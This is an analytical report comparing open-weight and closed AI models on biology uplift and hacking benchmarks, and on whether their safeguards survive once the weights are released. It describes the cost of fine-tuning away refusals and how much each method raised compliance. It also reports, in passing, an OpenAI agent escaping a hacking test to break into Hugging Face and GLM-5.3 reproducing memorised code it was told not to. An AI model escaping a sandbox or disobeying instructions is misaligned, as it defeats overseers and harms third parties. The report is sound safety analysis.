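Refusal rates are a poor guide to the worst a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model, as the gpt-oss study showed. They matter more for novices, the group that the 2025 thresholds focus on. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. A novice making similar requests wouldn't need to remove the model's safeguards or find a copy with them already removed.

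SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It bases this on open-weight models lagging closed ones by around four months, which is close to the usual estimates for general capability. The conclusion may well be right for biology, but it needs an estimate of the lag in biological capability, and it holds only if open-weight models really help the people who switch to them.

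### What novices achieve with a model

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models answering questions on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came closer to practice by testing people. Novices did eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a large uplift, but the tasks required no laboratory work.

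Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial that did require this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled a way of producing a virus, but used a harmless one. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

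| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Finished the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. On the main outcome, four people with models succeeded, compared with five without them.

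This contrasts sharply with the fourfold gain on computer tasks, and the participants' records suggest some reasons. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy when you can watch it. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

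Still, the trial does not rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of the five tasks, added afterwards, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Given the 6.6% success rate without models, that would mean about two more successes per hundred novices.

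The participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the later weeks. The trial therefore included the model that had led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, and a large uplift for ordinary novices now looks unlikely at that level of capability. This result doesn't make the precaution unreasonable, because Anthropic didn't have it in May 2025 and even a small uplift can matter when the harm is large enough.

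Hong and colleagues blocked all models except those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no participant used an open-weight model. No other published laboratory trial appears to have given novices one. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most had ten participants or fewer or covered short tasks. The result is still relevant because participants used the closed models without safety classifiers, much as they would use a downloaded model. An open-weight model of similar ability would probably have helped them about as much. The open-weight models of late 2026 are more capable than the models in the trial, and Hong and colleagues themselves caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

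A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But an attacker could also have more than eight weeks, more motivation than a paid volunteer, and some training. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from instructions. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. A case chosen for its success doesn't show how often such people fail, and skill with explosives may not carry over to viruses. But one result from the trial supports their argument. Researchers had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, which takes sterile technique and a trained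 eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

### Why the evidence is weaker than in cyber

For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight and closed models on the same tasks and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. A comparable measurement for biology would need published scores for both kinds of model on the same dangerous skills, and even then it would give only the lag on a test. Evaluators can test whether a model can exploit a security flaw by running the exploit, but nobody can responsibly test whether a novice with a model can make a biological weapon. They have to rely on questions and harmless substitutes, and how the scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question", as Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote of SecureBio's own benchmarks in *2025 in Review*.

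In biology, therefore, the first premise of the argument against closed developers' safeguards probably holds at the novice threshold, in the sense that open-weight models have caught up with the knowledge of closed models from mid-2025. It is far less certain that this knowledge gives a novice much practical help, and the same doubt applies to the closed models. If it helps little, the safeguards on a closed model of that level were preventing little harm, and a permissive open-weight model adds little risk. If it helps a lot, people can already get that help by downloading an open-weight model.

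Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with a current open-weight model, after removing its refusals, would do more to settle this than another set of benchmark scores. Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and by then closed developers had replaced most of the models in the trial. The delay matters less for an open-weight model, because people will still be able to download the same weights when the results come out.

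## Cyber capability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by about half a year. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Although the two estimates are similar, open-weight models became much better at hacking between July and October. When evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July, it could not turn a single browser flaw into a complete exploit. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that builds complete exploits by itself.

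### How evaluators test hacking

Evaluators use three kinds of test. One kind, the narrow task, checks a single skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 narrow tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

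Exploit development starts from a flaw that someone has already found. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the main test, ExploitBench, from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages:

1. It reaches the flawed code and makes the program crash.
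2. It reads and writes memory that should be out of bounds.
3. It takes control of what the program does next.
4. It runs any code it likes, which is called arbitrary code execution.

ExploitBench divides these stages into 16 smaller achievements, and CAISI reports the percentage of them that a model attains across all the flaws. A model can get a respectable score without finishing an exploit. A finished exploit still isn't a complete attack on a Chrome user, because Chrome runs web pages in a sandbox and an attacker usually needs another flaw to escape it.

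Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. In AISI's "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to one part of a corporate network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network has deliberate weaknesses, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds has therefore shown that it can attack a small, badly protected company, but it may not be able to attack a well-defended one.

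### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

On the narrow tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

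V4-Pro doesn't really fit that range. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even at release, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks but many narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a hacking skill or has failed to keep track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Open-weight models have also done badly on long software tasks, so poor planning is probably part of the explanation.

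CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, using its own tests. It had put the model six months behind the frontier in general capability, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. It still scored far below the best closed models of the day on CAISI's tests. CTF-Archive, the other test in the table, is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

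| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | not tested | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview led by a wide margin on ExploitBench but came second to GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive, so even among closed models the ranking depends on which skill is tested.

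CAISI ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, but left every model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2's refusals did not affect exploit development. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to continue in a check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

Some early reports rated GLM-5.2 more highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said in June that the model's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and cited evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. CAISI's figures don't support that for exploit development, where GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as either of those models. The companies may have been testing other skills. CAISI's tests are more informative about the danger from attackers because they measure how far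 a model gets towards a working attack.

### What cheap attempts are worth

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so it may have paid different prices.

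Low prices matter because models hack better when they can work for longer. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task models can handle, based on the time it would take a human. According to The Decoder, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million increased GPT-5.3-Codex's result from 3.1 hours to 10.5. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. With equal budgets in money instead, GLM-5.2 could have used roughly twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6, and the lag would probably have been shorter. Extra tokens don't help a model that is stuck, though, and V4-Pro did not outperform Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones" despite its low price.

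Another reason AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models is that it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Neither AISI nor CAISI fine-tuned GLM-5.2 the way OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss. They tested the model as Z.ai shipped it, and a capable attacker could have improved its performance.

AISI also warned against projecting its estimate forward. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models released in February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The four-month lag behind the February models didn't show whether open-weight developers would match the April models by August.

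### Kimi K3 falls short

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In joint testing by UK AISI and CAISI, it performed well below the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, all from the earlier stages, where it crashed the engine or gained some control over memory. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, so its true success rate at that step was probably below about 7%. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

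The gap was smaller on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Only closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten runs is a very rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If the rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That is more worrying for companies that don't monitor their networks, because monitoring gives a company the chance to notice the failed attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

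The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The assessment doesn't explain the difference, which is somewhat larger than chance alone would usually produce, so the institutes may have changed the set-up between the tests. On either figure, Kimi K3 is ahead of GLM-5.2, and both are far behind Mythos Preview. But a difference of two or three points between ExploitBench scores from different tests is weak evidence of a difference in capability.

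Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on one general index, only three months behind the closed frontier, but it did not complete a single exploit. A model's general lag can therefore be a very misleading guide to a specific dangerous skill. The institutes called their results preliminary, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability is less certain than those for other models because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

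### GLM-5.3 and its developer's figures

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, four weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, and published the weights about two weeks later. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model is about a tenth of Kimi K3's size, so it runs on much less hardware.

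Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the newest closed models, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the scores below. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. ExploitGym counts how many attack-development tasks a model completes, in this case within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
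| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of each other on CyberGym, too close to rank, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. Mythos 5 was well ahead at building exploits, completing nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks. KrASIA reasonably concluded that GLM-5.3 had made progress in a narrower set of capabilities and had not overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI overall.

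GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, and even CAISI's own two scores for GLM-5.2 differ by a few points. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% to 24%, and the jump from there to 54.4% is much too big to be an artefact of the set-up. The two models share a base, so the gain came from further training.

Z.ai also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. It credits these to its GLM models in general. The ledger is evidence that the models find flaws in real software, but the total depends heavily on how much code Z.ai had them search, so it can't be used to rank them against other developers' models.

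### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

On September 29, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 reportedly produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

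Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious hackers, while also helping defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells, as part of its own service, the safeguards it found missing from GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in portraying unguarded rivals as dangerous. It has less interest in announcing that a free model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, although by September it had newer models to sell. Other evaluators support the main points. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in the passage that Fasano and colleagues quote. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 and found that GLM-5.3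 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In these scenarios, a model has to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data.

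According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed ones. Irregular had first seen the same progression in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. This suggests a longer lag for multi-stage attacks than for single exploits, consistent with AISI's findings on the earlier models, although GLM-5.3 may well have been past GPT-5.2's level when its weights came out.

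Irregular's other tests give a reason to discount some scores for finding vulnerabilities. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to locate them. It found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. In a separate test, the model repeatedly output memorised code even though Irregular had forbidden it.

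A model that remembers the original version of a program can spot a planted flaw by looking for what has changed. This doesn't work on flaws that were in the original, which are the ones an attacker wants, so a high score on planted flaws may overstate how well a model finds real ones. Pogorelec adds that Irregular had seen closed models use memory this way too, so memory probably inflates the scores of open and closed models alike and explains little of the gap between them.

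The most practical demonstration came from Epoch AI on October 29. Open-source developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can read the fix and try to work out the flaw. Epoch had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox. The model produced working exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit required only one click from the victim. ExploitBench also gives models the patch for the flaw they have to exploit, so Epoch's result makes the benchmark harder to dismiss as artificial.

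This is still easier than finding the flaw. GPT-6 Astra did both in OpenAI's browser trial, and nobody has reported an open-weight model doing both.

### How near parity fits with a lag of half a year

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's capabilities index made for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on that index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This can look hard to reconcile with its CyberGym score, which is higher than Mythos 5's, and its exploit record, which is close to Mythos Preview's.

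Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, however, about six months before Epoch published its estimate on October 16. Counting back six to seven months from that date gives mid-March to mid-April, so a model about level with Mythos Preview would have roughly that lag, and the two results would agree. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release at the end of August instead gives February, before Mythos Preview existed. In that case, GLM-5.3 would have to be weaker on the index's other tests than it is at building exploits, which is also possible given its results on Irregular's longer attacks.

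GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym while Mythos 5 was a current model, so this result needs a different explanation. CyberGym, like CAISI's mathematics tests, is probably too easy to separate the strongest models. GLM-5.3's training had also concentrated on finding vulnerabilities. The two models differ clearly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are harder.

A half-year lag between open and closed models can look modest on a test. According to Lyptus Research figures reported by The Decoder, the length of hacking task models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. An open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. If most of a test's tasks are shorter than that, both models will pass nearly all of it. The closed model's advantage appears only on the longer tasks, which include most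 of the work of breaking into a large organisation.

For defenders, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill they are worried about. An attacker who wants to exploit a browser flaw after its fix is published could download a model with close to Mythos Preview's ability less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and less than three months after the first Mythos-class model went on public sale. An attacker planning a long intrusion had to wait longer, and the open-weight model is still much less reliable for that than the closed models would be without their safeguards.

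If open-weight developers also took six or seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, they would do so in March or April 2027. AISI's warning about projecting its July estimate applies here too, and the date depends on which capabilities open-weight developers choose to train for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be better at hacking, whereas Moonshot says it made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at it.

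## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

The third premise of the argument against closed developers' safeguards is that no safeguard survives the release of a model's weights. This premise holds for refusals and external filters, the safeguards developers use most. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may protect a model for much longer, at least in biology, but the best evidence for this comes from small models.

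### Why refusals and filters don't last

A model learns most of what it knows in its initial training. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests, using far less training, and this affects what the model will answer much more than what it knows. Further training can therefore remove the refusals and leave the knowledge intact. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. External filters are even easier to avoid, since users can leave them off.

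GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how little it costs to weaken an open-weight model's safeguards. When Z.ai released it, the model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy so that it refused only 2% to 12% of them and did no worse on science questions. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, this took about $4,400 of computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

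Fasano and colleagues tried three approaches to getting GLM-5.3 to comply in simulated attacks. It complied in 64% of attempts with the first, 92% with the second, and 100% with the third, which altered the model's weights. Claude refused when they used the first approach on it, and the other two need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. The comparison therefore reflects both the models' training and the fact that GLM-5.3 can be downloaded while Claude is offered as a service. Better refusal training might have helped GLM-5.3 resist the first approach, but it would probably have made little difference to the third.

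Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, since everyone else can download the result. Refusals and filters still have some use in an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues expect filters to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated people, and give honest companies a starting point for their own protections. For a determined attacker, hardware is a bigger obstacle. The weights of GLM-5.3 fill 141 files and need data-centre equipment, and the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum. But people can rent such equipment, and it is getting cheaper.

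### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to ensure that a model never learns dangerous material. Removing the refusals from such a model would achieve little, because an attacker would still have to teach the model the material.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Their filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and compared the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text had much less of this knowledge and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

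The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

The filter's resistance to 300 million tokens of training is the best result anyone has reported for a lasting safeguard, but that much training is cheap for such a small model. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had a seven-figure budget and could afford far more. Such an attacker might run out of suitable text before running out of money, so the filter's strength depends partly on how hard that text is to collect.

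The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. This is a serious limitation, because much of what a filter removes was already on the public internet. In the gpt-oss study, a web browser was one of the two things that most improved the model's biology scores. A filter probably does more to hinder a novice who doesn't know which documents matter than an expert who can supply them. It may also help where the missing knowledge is scattered over thousands of papers, too many to paste into a prompt.

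Filtering training data doesn't always work, and OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss had no clear effect. Casper and colleagues compare the studies and conclude that filtering can build a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes only a niche topic. One plausible reason is that a model can work out much of a niche topic from related material left in the training data. They also warn that the results may depend on details of the filter, which are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much they removed.

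The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. Filtering this broadly can remove useful knowledge. A model trained without most of virology is worse for vaccine research as well as for weapons. The developer may also not find out that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

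No one yet knows whether filtering works on a large model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A filter that misses one relevant document in a hundred might be good enough for a model of 7 billion parameters but useless for one a hundred times the size. The filter also has to work in every language on the internet. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they still relied on three studies from 2025. The largest open-weight model with a published test of its filtering appears to be gpt-oss-120b, and the result was discouraging.

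### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers have tried to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes one method. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The researchers reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning.

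Later tests were much less favourable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and an earlier one, and found that small changes to the attack, such as reordering the training examples, could defeat a defence that had looked strong. The original tests had measured resistance to particular attacks, but real attackers can keep changing their approach until one works. A defender has to anticipate all of these variations before release because the model can't be patched afterwards.

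"Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a trained model, have a similar record. According to Tse and colleagues, studies have found that these methods hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought the knowledge back. Even a method that erased it would share filtering's weakness, which is that a capable model can use whatever information an attacker puts in the prompt.

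Some newer proposals would avoid the problem. One is to train a model so that its dangerous skills sit in a separate module, which the developer withholds when it publishes the rest. Another is to encrypt part of the model so that it runs only on authorised hardware. Researchers have demonstrated the first only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the second on a frontier model. The separate module is more attractive for biology, since vetted scientists could still use the complete model through a service.

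Any safeguard meant to survive the release of weights has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish a modified copy, which is much harder than withstanding a typical attacker.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Work on biological weapons depends heavily on specific knowledge, such as the properties of particular pathogens and the ways particular procedures fail. A model can be excellent at mathematics, programming and most of science without this knowledge, so a developer can try to remove it, even if the boundary between it and other scientific knowledge is blurred.

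Hacking is much harder to separate from a model's other abilities. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory and test its guesses. Programmers do the same to fix bugs. A developer could delete every published exploit from the training data and still produce a model with most of the skills needed to write one. Casper and colleagues therefore list hacking as an open question for data filtering.

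A model can also learn hacking by practice, without any text on the subject. A computer can check at once whether an exploit works, and training can reward the attempts that succeed. A biological protocol has to be tested in a laboratory. Missing hacking knowledge is therefore easier to replace than missing virology knowledge.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit them rose more than the company had intended. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, so if Z.ai left anything out of the base model's training data, that did not prevent the increase. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that developers have some control over these skills. But if one company can more than double a model's exploit score through further training, another may be able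 to restore the skills that Moonshot reduced. That would be harder than removing refusals and would need a skilled team, so Moonshot's approach may still delay misuse.

### What Z.ai's two-week delay could achieve

A developer that can't build lasting safeguards into a model's weights can still control when it releases the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while security partners tested the model. Z.ai reported in the model card that GLM-5.3's cyber skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

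Z.ai used the time to finish its safety assessments and strengthen its protections. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the protections included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Most of these protections apply only to Z.ai's own service. The refusal training comes with the weights, but other people removed it within days.

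The delay gave partners time to use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers had it, and gave Z.ai a last chance to cancel the release if the tests revealed something worse than the company expected.

But two weeks is a short time to repair software. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and even then many users install the fix late. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai's public ledger already listed over 1,000 flaws rated critical or high, according to Axios. Anthropic gave its partners over two months with Mythos Preview before it sold a model of that class to the public, and Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's public version also had safeguards that stayed in force, while Z.ai's restrictions ended when the two weeks were over.

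Outside evaluators needed longer too. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 when the weights had been out for 20 days, and Anthropic published its own after 32 days. If Z.ai had waited for either, it would have had independent evidence of the model's capabilities before irreversibly releasing the weights. CAISI put the model about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure of cyber skill, so the two weeks lengthened the lag only slightly.

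Holding back the larger model also did nothing to keep attackers from using a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash, to build exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already published Flash's weights when those of the full model were still to come. In one of Anthropic's later sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits. Vonk reports that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

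### Z.ai's reasons and the reaction

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control those tools. It offered to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the weights.

An incident the previous month supported its case. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 after the guardrails on leading American models prevented their use. Safeguards that block victims as well as attackers do harm as well as good, and a defender with its own copy of a model doesn't have to persuade a provider to allow its work. This is a strong reason to give defenders good access, but it doesn't establish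 that everyone should have the weights, because vetted access to a service could have met the same need if the companies had arranged it in time.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI in Beijing, welcomed the delay. He told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before, and he called it a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia later wrote its risk management framework with Z.ai, so it isn't an independent judge of the company. Wagner's narrower point still seems right. A public delay sets a precedent that people can hold Z.ai and its rivals to next time.

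American developers were more critical. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk notes that Fasano and colleagues don't mention the two-week wait, and that both accounts can be true, since Z.ai may have worked hard on safeguards that turned out to be removable. The disagreement is largely over whether to judge a developer by its effort or by the safeguards that remain after release, which are the only ones that limit what attackers can do.

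Western observers outside the big developers were divided. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, called the release another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities, in a post quoted by traeai. On October 6 he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. The absence of known attacks was modest evidence at best, because victims often discover intrusions late and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

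By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that he took as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, as people rushed to repair the internet. A wave of disclosures can come from defenders as easily as attackers, and we can't tell from it whether the people involved used open-weight or closed models. So Black October is evidence that AI is changing security quickly, but only weak evidence about the effect of releasing GLM-5.3.

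### Licences and hosting platforms

The full GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, has its own licence, while the 320-billion-parameter Flash has the permissive MIT licence. The Chinese site Ifeng's *GLM-5.3* reports that the full model's licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That covers a few very large cloud companies, which are the users most likely to obey a licence and among the least likely to be planning an attack. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but is little use against an anonymous hacker.

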